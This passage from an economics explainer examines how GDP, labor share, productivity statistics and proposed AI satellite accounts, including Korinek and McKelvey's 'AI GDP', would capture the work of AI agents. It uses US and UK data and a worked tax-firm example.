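An AI model is also intellectual property, so a vendor could transfer one to a foreign subsidiary without moving a server or an engineer. The subsidiary's country would then gain GDP from agents that worked for customers elsewhere. Ireland's remedy would be hard to copy, because statisticians would have to separate the wear on foreign-owned models and servers from all other wear, and the ONS cannot yet separate out even investment in data centers. Net national income avoids this problem because it subtracts all wear, and it can be compared across countries. It is probably the better figure for most countries to report alongside GDP.

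Khder and colleagues think extra indicators are not enough and want clearer rules about who economically owns intellectual property. They also consider dividing a multinational's profits between countries by formula. For a company whose agents do most of the work, a formula based on payroll could divide profits very differently from one based on sales.

GDP can also miss income that a country earns. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a stylized case in which the chip designer Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data center then buys the server for $50,000. US accounts record $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, which cancel out, and no export for the $30,000 that Nvidia added. Epoch AI estimates that such omissions lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage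 points over the past year. Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's earnings, though it has other errors and was 0.9% below GDP in early 2026.

### Dividing by people plus agents

Since agents do the work, they could be counted in the denominator of output per worker. If the tax firm's agents count as the six preparers they replaced, returns per worker fall back to 500. That is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, meaning whether a return takes less work than it used to, but total factor productivity measures this without anyone having to decide how many agents equal one worker.

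Counting agents as part of the population would make output per person misleading. In the economy of ten preparers and one owner, GDP per head would fall from $90,900 to $58,800 when the six agents were added, although total income was the same. If the six former preparers then found jobs and GDP rose to $1.48 million, GDP per head would be $87,100, still lower than at the start, even though the eleven people's total income had risen 48%.

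GDP per person is a rough measure of welfare because people live on the income it measures. Agents don't, so counting them in the population would turn it into a measure of average output per producer. Korinek and McKelvey use conventional GDP to track economic welfare from a human perspective and a separate AI GDP to track the productive capacity of AI.

### What the labor share can and can't show

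The labor share should be among the first figures to fall when agents replace people and the owners keep the saving. Coyle and Poquiz recommend watching it. They cite a study by Minniti and co-authors that used patent data and found falling labor shares in regions with more AI innovation.

But labor's share of value added can also fall for other reasons. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of value added. If new tariffs add $5 to the total, their share drops to 57%, although employers have gained nothing. It drops by the same amount if owners earn an extra $5 and spend all of it replacing worn-out chips. Leaving out taxes on production and imports would remove the first distortion, and using net value added would remove the second.

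The choice affects how recent US figures look. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share of nonfarm businesses at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Joel Prakken's calculation for Haver Analytics, which found no recent decline, leaves out indirect taxes, which have surged with customs duties. It shows a fall of about 8 percentage points between 2000 and 2022, before firms had agents of today's kind. A low labor share is therefore weak evidence that agents are reducing it, unless it falls faster in the industries that use them most.

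The labor share also does not show who owns the capital. The last column of the table assumes that all eleven people in the small economy own equal shares of the firm and the provider.

| Question | Figure | Before agents | Agents, one owner | Agents, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does an hour of human work go with? | Output per hour | $50 | $125 | $125 |
| How much paid work do people have? | Hours per person | 1,818 | 727 | 727 |
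| How much income is there on average? | Net national income per person | $90,900 | $90,900 | $90,900 |
| How much of it comes from working? | Labor share | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| What does the person in the middle get? | Median income | $80,000 | $0 | $61,800 |

(The economy has no foreign owners or wear on equipment, so net national income equals GDP.)

Median income is the only figure that differs between the last two columns, and the only one in the table that redistribution would change. If the government taxed the single owner and paid each of the six former preparers $40,000, median income would rise from zero to $40,000.

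## What do official figures show so far?

If firms are handing work to agents, output per hour should be one of the first official figures to show it, and in the United States it is rising quickly. Output per hour at nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026), which covers the latest release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%, which would compound to 4.9% over a full year at the same pace.

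The bureau's first estimate of productivity growth was 3.6%. The revised figure is 1.3 points higher, and nearly all of the difference comes from output. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had meanwhile raised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76% of GDP, so if the extra 0.9 points were all theirs, their output grew about 1.2 points faster than the first estimate assumed.

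Output per hour rose a smaller 2.4% over the whole year to the third quarter. The first estimate, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), was lower. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month over the summer, and Mutikani suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why hiring was weak while GDP grew. That is close to circular, because measured productivity rises when output grows with little hiring, and the surge itself still needs to be explained.

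In Britain, output per hour rose 2.5% over the same year, according to the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026). Output rose 2.0% and hours fell 0.5%, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) in *Q3 2026*. Output per worker also rose 2.0%, so the number of people at work hardly changed. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles cite a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that AI adoption may explain part of Britain's strong quarter, but they don't give a figure for how much.

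### AI investment and its imports

In official figures, AI is easiest to see in investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, cites the BEA's first estimate that US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew 37.4%, and investment in software grew 9.6%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the later upward revision to data centers, software and consumer spending.

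An item's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its own growth rate times its share of GDP, so the 37.4% growth in spending on computers adds less than it might appear to. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), reports that US companies invested about three times as much in software as in computer hardware in 2025. At that ratio, software's 9.6% growth would add about three-quarters as much to GDP growth as computers' 37.4%. The ratio has probably fallen since, because spending on computers has grown so fast.

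Carpinelli and colleagues report that IT-related investment in the national accounts grew at annual rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter it added 7.6 percentage points to growth in private fixed investment. Total growth was only 7.1%, so all other private fixed investment combined shrank. The effect on GDP was much smaller because much of the hardware was imported.

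Suppose a company builds a data center for $100 million. It spends $60 million on imported servers and $40 million on American builders and engineers. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. (As with the Nvidia chip, the accounts may also miss part of what American designers earn on the servers.)

Economists disagree about what is left after this subtraction. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), an Econbrowser post by the economist Menzie Chinn, compares, for the third quarter of 2026, the contribution of computer and software investment with the subtraction for imported computers, parts and semiconductors. They are about the same size, so on this comparison the boom added almost nothing to growth.

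Analysts at the firm Euler are more pessimistic. They told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the quarter. The article concludes that AI spending is holding back the US economy.

Euler may well be right about the size of the subtraction, but the conclusion doesn't follow. National accountants subtract an imported server only because they have already counted it in investment. In the data center example, the subtraction is $60 million, and the project still raises GDP by $40 million.

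An import can lower measured GDP only if statisticians miss the matching purchase, which may have happened to some extent. Kommersant reports that companies rushed to import equipment before a 15% tariff on polysilicon products took effect on December 4. Chips in a warehouse should count as inventories. If surveys miss some of them, measured growth is too low in the quarter they arrive and too high later, when companies install them.

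Chinn's comparison is also imprecise. Its investment figure includes many computers and much software that companies buy for purposes other than AI, and it leaves out data center buildings and power stations, which are mostly produced domestically. AI's net contribution is therefore probably above zero, but far below what the growth rates for computers suggest.

This arithmetic doesn't show what would have happened without the boom. Residential investment fell 3.3% in the quarter, and Rainey blames data centers for displacing home building. If the same builders would otherwise have built houses, part of AI's $40 million in the example replaced other output.

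Investment figures also can't show how much work agents do. A server adds the same amount to GDP when a company buys it, whether agents then use it around the clock or it sits idle. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that services from the new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did, if prices and utilization hold. Their estimate covers only services sold to final users at home and abroad, so it leaves out fees like the tax firm's.

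### What the Federal Reserve's economists found

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board review the evidence up to about June 2026. They judge AI's effects on the labor market to be small and somewhat mixed so far, with signs of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on productivity also looks small. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread, so they think something else probably caused it.

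This timing argument has a limit, because whatever started the pickup could have faded while AI took its place. But it fits another finding by Carollo and colleagues, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They don't expect this to last, and think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity.

The paper reports that demand from data centers has already raised the price of memory chips, and that software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. If the price indexes ignore the value of the new features, some of the measured inflation is actually growth in output.

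### Half of productivity growth from software

Other economists think AI's effect on the official figures is already large. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) attribute half of US labor productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and software research. Growth averaged 2% a year in that period, 1.2 percentage points faster than between 2012 and 2017, and software also accounts for half of that acceleration.

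They get there with growth accounting, by adding two effects:

production effect = TFP growth in making software × software production's share of the economy

use effect = growth in software per hour worked × share of income that goes to software

For example, if software production is 5% of the economy and its TFP grows 12% a year, the production effect is 0.6 percentage points. If software also earns 5% of income and the amount of software per hour worked grows 8%, the use effect is 0.4 percentage points. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to what Bontadini and colleagues (2025) report in a longer draft, where production alone accounts for about 30% of productivity growth.

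The draft also explains why AI might show up in national growth sooner than earlier technologies did. A new technology adds little to growth while the industry that makes it is tiny. Steam engine production reached 4% of GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology arrived. Software production and delivery already make up about 4% of GDP in some economies.

Bontadini and colleagues disagree with the Federal Reserve's economists, Carollo and colleagues, largely over what counts as AI. Both groups find that productivity growth sped up before ChatGPT was released. Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, so they see the speedup as too early for it to have caused. Bontadini and colleagues also count earlier machine learning, and emphasize 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. They therefore treat the same speedup as evidence that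 AI raised productivity.

The inference from software to AI is weak because software also includes payroll programs, video calls and online storage. If a tenth of software's contribution came from machine learning, AI's share would be 0.1 points a year instead of 1. Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI is above all a better way to make software, so its effects should appear there first. That is a good reason to look at software, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from AI. The use effect also covers only software that accountants treat as an asset, so the tax firm's monthly fee for agents would add nothing to it.

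For the longer run, the draft estimates that AI could add as much as 1 point a year to US productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. Other forecasts for the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Most of those come from a different method, which multiplies a chain of assumptions about tasks. Roughly following an OECD study, the draft gives this example:

30% of tasks exposed to AI × 20% of those worth automating × 30% cost saving ÷ 10 years = 0.18 points a year

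If 60% of the exposed tasks were worth automating, the estimate would triple to 0.54 points. Official figures cannot yet show which percentage is right.

### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

Comparing industries avoids having to decide what started the national pickup. BEA economists Highfill and Samuels did this in two 2026 working papers, which the website New Space Economy summarizes. They use official accounts that split each industry's growth into capital, labor, purchased inputs and TFP. They measure how growth changed after 2021 in the quarter of industries with the highest reported AI use in 2022, and compare that with the change in other industries. This removes fixed differences between industries and anything that affected all of them in the same year.

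In the AI-intensive industries, TFP growth was about 2 percentage points a year higher. Output per hour grew about 1 point faster, though this result is less certain. Labor contributed less to growth, whether or not workers had a college degree, and so did purchased inputs, mainly services. The TFP result may be larger because using fewer purchased services for the same output raises TFP but not output per hour.

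The second paper, from April, reports that output prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2.3 points a year more slowly, and that lower labor costs account for about 1.1 points of that. Labor's share of costs fell, while the shares of capital and materials rose. The tax firm would produce a similar pattern if it passed part of its savings on to customers.

These effects look too large to come from AI alone. In late 2023, only 3.9% of US businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services. Use was higher in the top quarter of industries, and large firms adopt AI more often. But even if AI users produced a fifth of those industries' output, their efficiency would have had to rise 10% a year to create a 2-point gap.

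Some of the gap probably reflects the recovery from the pandemic, which affected industries differently in 2022 and 2023. When Highfill and Samuels sort industries by their AI use in 2018 instead, the productivity results weaken, although AI-intensive industries still appear to save labor. The method also measures only relative change. If growth rose by 1 point in AI-intensive industries and fell by 1 point elsewhere, the gap would be 2 points even if the economy as a whole gained nothing.

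The economist Philip Luck reaches a different result in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written in July 2026 for the Washington think tank CSIS. Luck tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries' growth in hours slowed after 2022 or whose productivity growth sped up through 2024. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept through 2020 and 2021 did predict the slowdown in hours, even when Luck added each AI measure to the regression.

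On this account, firms kept staff because they expected a rebound and later let the surplus shrink, which raised output per hour without any new technology. This could also explain Highfill and Samuels' result. If the industries that use the most AI also kept the most surplus staff, their method would attribute the later cuts to AI.

Luck's national figures are consistent with this. Output per hour has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019, but output has grown no faster than before. Annual growth in labor input fell by about 1.3 percentage points. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. Luck also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series for total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked. It grew just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

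But agents that replace staff would also leave output unchanged and reduce hours, as they do at the tax firm. Luck allows for this, but objects that growth in capital slowed too, which is hard to reconcile with large investments in labor-saving technology. That objection has some force, but a firm that rents agents by the month adds nothing to its own measured capital. Only the vendor's servers and models would show up, and only if they are in the country. The San Francisco series doesn't rule out an effect from AI either. If AI works mainly by giving people more software to use (Bontadini and colleagues' use effect), its contribution counts as capital and TFP can stay flat.

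Since July, output has also sped up, which is more like the 1990s. But one strong quarter is limited evidence, and output per hour grew 2.4% over the latest year, the same as Luck's average since 2022.

| Study | Years compared | What counts as AI | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carollo and colleagues | Recent years, before and after generative AI spread | Mainly generative AI | Small |
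| Bontadini and colleagues | 2017–2024 with 2012–2017 | Software and software research | About 1 point a year |
| Highfill and Samuels | After 2021 with earlier years | Industries with the highest AI use in 2022 | TFP growth 2 points higher in those industries |
| CSIS | Since 2022 with 2013–2019 | Six measures of exposure to AI | None visible |

The choice of years matters nearly as much as the definition of AI. Bontadini and colleagues count 2018 and 2019 as part of the boom, while Luck counts them in the slow period before it. Strong growth in those two years therefore raises Bontadini and colleagues' estimate and narrows the gap Luck finds between the two periods.

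### When statisticians recount the workers

All four studies depend on figures for how much people work, which statisticians later revise. Once a year, the BLS replaces its survey-based estimate of payroll jobs with a fuller count. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in March 2026, lowered hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. That alone raised estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 from an annual rate of 4.9% to 5.2%. Estimated growth for 2024 rose by 0.2 points, to 3.0%. The recount and a strong first estimate for the end of 2025 together raised average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

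In its next release, reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, the bureau cut its estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8% because it had revised output growth from 2.6% to 1.5%. It also lowered its estimate for all of 2025 from 2.2% to 2.1%. In a single quarter, errors in output can matter more than errors in hours. The recount of jobs mattered more over longer periods because it lowered hours in six consecutive quarters.

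Agents would have to replace a lot of work to raise output per hour by 0.2% in a year. Suppose that firms like the tax firm accounted for one in every 300 hours worked in the country, and that all of them switched to agents in the same year. If nobody they let go found other work, national hours would fall by 0.2% and output per hour would rise by 0.2%. The recount changed the 2024 figures for hours and output per hour by the same amounts, though no one lost a job as a result.

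Britain's correction was much larger. The ONS used to estimate hours by asking people in its Labour Force Survey how long they had worked. The ONS (2026) explained in June that these estimates became more uncertain as response rates fell, though response has since recovered to near its pre-pandemic level. In September the ONS published a new method that combines several sources, and in November it adopted the method for its headline figures. According to *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026), the old approach had increasingly overstated average hours.

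| Change in | Old figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK output per hour, average per year, 2009–2019 | +0.7% | +1.3% |
| UK output per hour, 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | +3.4% | +8.8% |
| UK average weekly hours, 2007–2024 | +1% | −5% |
| US output per hour, 2024 | +2.8% | +3.0% |
| US output per hour, third quarter of 2025, annual rate | +4.9% | +5.2% |

The two British productivity figures for 2019 to 2026 use the same output, which rose 7.9%, but different measures of hours worked. Hours fell 0.9% by the new method and must have risen about 4% by the old one. A chart that switched from the old series to the new one in the latest quarter would show a false jump of about 5% in productivity.

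*Revision of labour* (2026), by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, reports that the change moves the UK from second worst to second best in the G7 for productivity growth between 2007 and 2019. It did not alter British incomes or output. Output per hour is still 10% higher in France and 20% higher in Germany than in Britain, so the gap must have opened earlier than most people thought.

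Estimates of recent productivity growth also depend on how workers are counted. In *UK national productivity trends*, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) found that output per worker rose 0.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using the survey's count of workers, and 2.8% using payroll tax records. They attribute the difference to sampling problems in the survey. Someone who used the survey alone would have concluded that AI had done nothing for British productivity, but the payroll figures are consistent with a substantial effect.

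The correction to Britain's growth between 2009 and 2019 was 0.6 points a year, twice what Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to add in Europe. The US correction for 2024 was far smaller than their estimate of 1 point a year for the US, but about as large as the 0.18 points in their example of the task method. Unless AI's effect is near the top of the range of estimates, a country could mistake the effect of counting its workers better for the effect of AI agents, or the reverse.

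Better counting won't show why hours fell. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* argues that a rise in productivity is not a gain in capability if it happens because labor input stopped growing, especially as output grew more slowly than in the late 2010s. That may be right about Britain so far, but as a general rule it would miss gains from agents, which can let a firm do the same work with fewer people.

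The institute also points out that payroll tax records don't contain the hours people actually work. If firms that adopt agents cut hours instead of jobs, the effect on labor would appear only in the figures for hours, which the ONS has just had to correct back to 1997.

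## Should there be a separate account for AI?

The US national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels point out, so economists have to use software spending or survey answers as proxies. Statisticians could add a line for AI in a satellite account, which regroups official figures around one subject without changing headline GDP. The BEA already has satellite accounts for subjects such as tourism, outdoor recreation and the digital economy. According to Highfill and colleagues, the marine economy made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0%. The same product can belong to several accounts, so adding their shares together would count some products more than once. An AI account would overlap with the digital economy account, since both would include software.

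### How accountants would build one

Accountants first choose the relevant products in the supply and use tables and estimate how much of each product is AI. They then use the tables to work out the value added, jobs and pay behind that output.

Suppose an industry sells $200 million of software services, including $60 million of AI agents. It adds $120 million of value and pays 500 employees a total of $50 million. Since AI is 30% of sales, accountants would put $36 million of value added, 150 jobs and $15 million of pay into the AI account. That assumes agents need as many people per dollar of sales as ordinary software does. If they need half as many, the AI account should have about 88 jobs.

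Which products an AI account should cover depends on the definition of AI. Most US agencies' definitions mention both hardware and software, so an account could include chips. Highfill and colleagues think one could also argue for including data center construction.

A recent change in Britain shows how much a measure depends on its scope. In August 2026 the ONS widened its definition of digital infrastructure. The new measure puts investment in 2025 at £11.2 billion, three times the old figure (Stan 2026, *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*). It includes data centers, cables and the software that runs IT systems (City AM, *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned*). Under the new definition, investment fell 4% in 2025.

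### Finding the AI inside a product category

Estimating the AI share is the hardest part, because hardly any product category separates AI from everything else. Highfill and colleagues review the sources the BEA could use, all of which have serious gaps.

US trade data list dozens of kinds of semiconductor but mix AI chips with other chips. The market research firm IDC sells revenue figures for AI hardware, software and services, but the BEA may not be able to afford the data. Chip makers' annual reports are free, but they may not separate American production from foreign production.

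To estimate AI production in software, accountants could count the data scientists, testers and database architects in the industries that write it. These people also do work unrelated to AI, so the count would give a ceiling or a trend at best. It would also mislead in the case that matters most here, because the estimate of a software company's AI production would fall if the company replaced its testers with agents.

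The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in its 2019 survey, and 2,590 reported spending on it. The foundation has not asked consistently since then. Highfill and colleagues say that adding such questions to government surveys permanently would take many years.

In *AI and growth*, Allas (2026) tried to isolate AI's share of British investment from published data. The data cover 62 industry groups and 10 types of asset, and Allas sorted the 620 combinations by how likely they were to involve AI. Software that computing companies buy or write is "probably" AI-related, software in any other industry is "possibly" AI-related, and vehicles are "unlikely" to be.

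| Investment, excluding housing | Growth per year, 2022–2025 | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Probably AI-related | 13.7% | about 13% |
| Possibly AI-related | 6.4% | about 67% |
| Unlikely to be AI-related | 0.6% | the rest |

Even the "probably" group includes some spending unrelated to AI, so AI's share of the increase could be anywhere from less than 13% to about 80%. Allas concludes that it would be premature to credit AI with most of Britain's investment recovery. A more precise estimate would require data that no one has collected, especially on software.

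### Britain's plan

The ONS committed to an AI account in September 2026. It intends this "thematic account" to follow the core principles of the national accounts, so the results should be comparable with GDP. Like the BEA economists, the ONS starts from products. It has chosen several product categories relevant to AI and explained each choice.

The ONS also expects the work to resolve questions of residence and economic ownership. Suppose an American company's data center in Britain earns £100 million a year from customers in France. If a British subsidiary owns the servers, Britain records £100 million of exports. If the American parent owns them and pays the subsidiary £20 million to maintain them, Britain may record only the £20 million. An account of AI in Britain could therefore differ fivefold depending on which company owns the same servers.

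In July, the ONS (2026) listed the account among its main deliverables for the coming year, along with a plan to improve it later. *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (ONS, 2026), published in August, belongs to the same series. The ONS also plans to restart its Digital Economy Survey, partly to measure AI's effect on the economy, starting with question tests and a pilot. It hopes to publish experimental estimates of data as an asset by the end of 2026.

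The ONS has postponed adding questions about globalization to its new annual business survey, and slow recruitment in the teams that cover trade in services and the balance of payments will push some of their work past March 2027. The ONS will also need several years to adapt its systems to Britain's new industrial classification. The first version of the AI account will therefore probably have to rely on existing data, in which the AI share of most categories is uncertain.

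The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the AI sector's revenue at £23.9 billion and its value added at £11.8 billion. Those figures cover companies rather than products, so they presumably leave out a bank that builds agents for its own use.

### The United States and international bodies

In the United States, the BEA's work on AI has so far been research. Highfill and colleagues described their 2025 paper as a starting point for discussion. An official satellite account needs its own staff and often data from private vendors, and Congress or another government agency usually provides the money. In a June blog post, Arora (2026), the BEA's director, described three broad aspects of measuring AI, including its effect on workers and productivity. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact* asks whether the statistics need a "paradigm shift" or just better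 data in a few areas.

A BEA working paper from July 2026 compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that did six months later, TechInformed reports. Firms' survey answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 the forecasts were close, as just over 20% of firms expected to use AI and just over 21% did. That makes the survey a reasonable guide to adoption, but an account of AI production would need data on sales and costs.

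The main international step is the 2025 SNA's line for AI within software. It covers AI as an asset and leaves out the tax firm's monthly fees. Expert groups at the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, have recommended a common definition of AI for household surveys. The definition, which Statistics Austria adapted from the EU's, would make answers from different countries easier to compare, but it doesn't specify which products an accountant should include.

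Brookings wants the United States to go further and track AI's inputs and services, its effects on work, and its use at home. It proposes extended tables that trace AI across borders, for instance by linking an American AI service to the foreign energy and hardware used to provide it. These tables would show where the computing happens even when the invoice comes from somewhere else, but compilers don't yet have the location data they would need.

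Brookings would also subtract AI's hidden costs, such as data breaches, lost privacy and damage to the value of creative work. These costs are real, but GDP does not subtract such losses for any other industry. If the AI account subtracted them, it would no longer show AI's share of GDP, so statisticians would do better to publish them alongside the account.

### An island of machines

Korinek and McKelvey's proposal is more radical than a satellite account. They imagine all data centers and AI research labs on an island that imports electricity, chips and human labor from the rest of the economy and exports AI services, such as agents that prepare tax returns. "AI GDP" is the island's GDP, meaning its final products minus its imports.

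Training and research count as investment because they produce models that the island will use later. Chips don't affect the sum because the island imports them, and the import cancels the investment. That leaves electricity and two kinds of human labor to subtract.

| Billions of dollars, United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
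| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus pay of people who build and run the services | 1.9 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| Minus pay of data center staff | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding. The 2025 figure is a little under 1% of US GDP, and Korinek and McKelvey compare it to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

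Company accounts don't provide the numbers at the top of the table, so Korinek and McKelvey start from estimates of AI data centers' electricity use. They convert the electricity into hours of chip use and multiply the hours by the lowest contract price for renting each kind of chip. If each chip draws one kilowatt, for example, a million kilowatt-hours gives a million chip-hours, which cost $2 million at $2 an hour. This method puts US computing for AI at $219 billion in 2025. A second estimate, from worldwide chip sales, is roughly the same after adjusting for its wider coverage.

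The paper then splits the computing evenly between training models and running them for users. It adds its 50% markup to the second half, which raises that half from $109.6 billion of computing to $164.4 billion of AI services.

Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper states that Korinek wrote it as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and a professor at the University of Virginia. An AI company has an interest in large figures for AI's growth, so it helps that the main assumptions are simple enough for readers to change them and redo the calculations.

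### From 145% growth to 2,600%

AI GDP grew about 145% in both 2024 and 2025 at current prices, and about 2,600% a year in real terms.

The gap comes from the deflators. By Korinek and McKelvey's index, the price of an answer from a model of given ability falls about 16-fold a year. Spending on running models grew 2.4-fold in 2025, so the volume of AI services grew about 39-fold. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year. Physical computing roughly tripled, so the volume of training grew about ninefold. The two halves have equal weight, so total output grew about 24-fold, or 2,270%. AI GDP grew slightly faster because the electricity and labor they subtract grew more slowly than output.

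The island sold 39 times as much in 2025 as in 2024 but earned only 2.4 times as much money. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth", in which a country produces more but the price of its exports falls so far that it gains little. They think the pattern may weaken, because computing is getting more expensive and companies are using AI tools much more.

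Estimated AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion at 2023 prices, more than all of US GDP in 2023. Users bought that much AI only because its price had fallen so far, and many of the additional answers were probably worth very little to them. The real series is best read as a growth index, because its dollar levels have no useful meaning.

Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for the boost to US real GDP growth was 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Simple arithmetic gives figures close to these. AI services were about 0.1% of GDP in 2023. If the same money bought 16 times as much a year later, the extra output would be worth 15 × 0.1%, or 1.5% of GDP, at 2023 prices. The same calculation with the 2024 share of 0.23% gives about 3.5%.

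Applying the same reasoning to the tax firm shows why this is an upper bound. The firm pays $60,000 for agents. If that money buys 16 times as much the next year, the extra work is worth $900,000 at the old prices, or 90% of the firm's sales. By that reasoning, the firm's output should nearly double, from 5,000 returns to 9,500. But its 5,000 customers each need one return, and four preparers still have to check them. The firm would more likely buy the same amount of agents' work for a sixteenth of the price and save about $56,000, or 5.6% of its sales.

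The bound also rises automatically with spending on AI. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 8 points in 2026, which is too high to rule out much, since the whole US economy grew at an annual rate of around 4% in its best recent quarter.

### Changing the assumptions

No one outside the companies has good data on how they divide their computing or what margin they earn. Korinek and McKelvey say they based the even split on anecdotal evidence and have limited information on margins. The table shows their 2025 figures recalculated with one assumption changed at a time.

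| Assumption | AI GDP in 2025 | Growth in quality-adjusted AI output |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $251 billion | 2,270% |
| 30% of computing runs models for users | $233 billion | 1,680% |
| 70% of computing runs models for users | $268 billion | 2,860% |
| No markup on services | $196 billion | 2,270% |
| Markup of 100% | $306 billion | 2,270% |
| Price of an answer falls 40% a year | $251 billion | 550% |

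The split hardly affects the dollar figure, because computing counts toward AI GDP in either half. The markup matters more, since every ten percentage points changes the figure by $11 billion. A markup that varies over time can also change the growth rate. With a markup of 100% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, AI GDP would have grown 100% in 2025 instead of 145%.

Real growth depends most on the price index. The last row uses Zhu's estimate of how far list prices fall at constant capability, which cuts growth to 550% a year, about a quarter of the published rate. That supports Korinek and McKelvey's argument that growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the improvement. But most of that growth comes from training, whose separate deflator also relies on benchmarks. It is therefore safe to say that AI output is growing very fast, but not to cite a figure such as 2,600%.

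AI GDP also includes free use. Because Korinek and McKelvey measure computing instead of sales, an answer from a free chatbot counts as if the company had sold it at a 50% markup. They present this as an advantage over figures based on revenue, which it is for measuring how much AI people use. But the $164 billion they call "AI services revenue" therefore includes a value for answers that nobody paid for.

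### Objections to the island

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) treats the $250 billion as market spending that is clearly already part of GDP. This is largely right, though not exact because some AI use is free, so AI GDP should not be added to ordinary GDP.

*Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review note on the paper, accepts the method as an important early contribution but argues that readers should take the growth rates as signals of productive capacity. It calls the difference between what AI could produce and what the economy gets from it the "Capacity–Realization Gap", and proposes satellite accounts with a range around each estimate. Korinek and McKelvey largely agree, writing that AI capacity may or may not lead to similar gains in people's welfare. The ranges would be an improvement because the figures in the table above vary so much.

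It is also hard to draw the boundary of a separate AI account. Korinek and McKelvey want AI GDP to measure the value that comes from computation rather than from human brainpower, and they attribute the markup on services, about $55 billion in 2025, mainly to the models. But people designed those models, and part of the markup repays AI companies for researchers' salaries. The calculation subtracts only the pay of people who build and run the services, so AI GDP still includes some value that came from human brainpower.

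Unlike a real country, the AI island also has no inhabitants who live on its income. Shareholders and lenders in the ordinary economy own the chips and models, so the island's gross national income would be close to zero. Like Irish GDP in 2015, AI GDP describes where production happens but not who receives the money.

AI GDP is a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract the cost of replacing equipment, which wears out quickly. If half of the $219 billion of computing in 2025 only paid for replacing worn-out chips and buildings, net AI GDP would be about $141 billion, compared with $251 billion gross.

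### What each account would show

Suppose the tax firm's $60,000 fee to its agent provider covers $40,000 of computing and a 50% markup. Using Korinek and McKelvey's ratios, electricity costs about $2,000 and the people who run the service and the data center earn about $4,000. A satellite account that covered both the provider and the data center would record $58,000 of value added, including the $4,000 of pay. AI GDP would be $54,000, because the island treats human work as an import. Adding the pay back for the whole country would raise 2025 AI GDP from $251 billion to about $262 billion.

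| | Satellite account | AI GDP |
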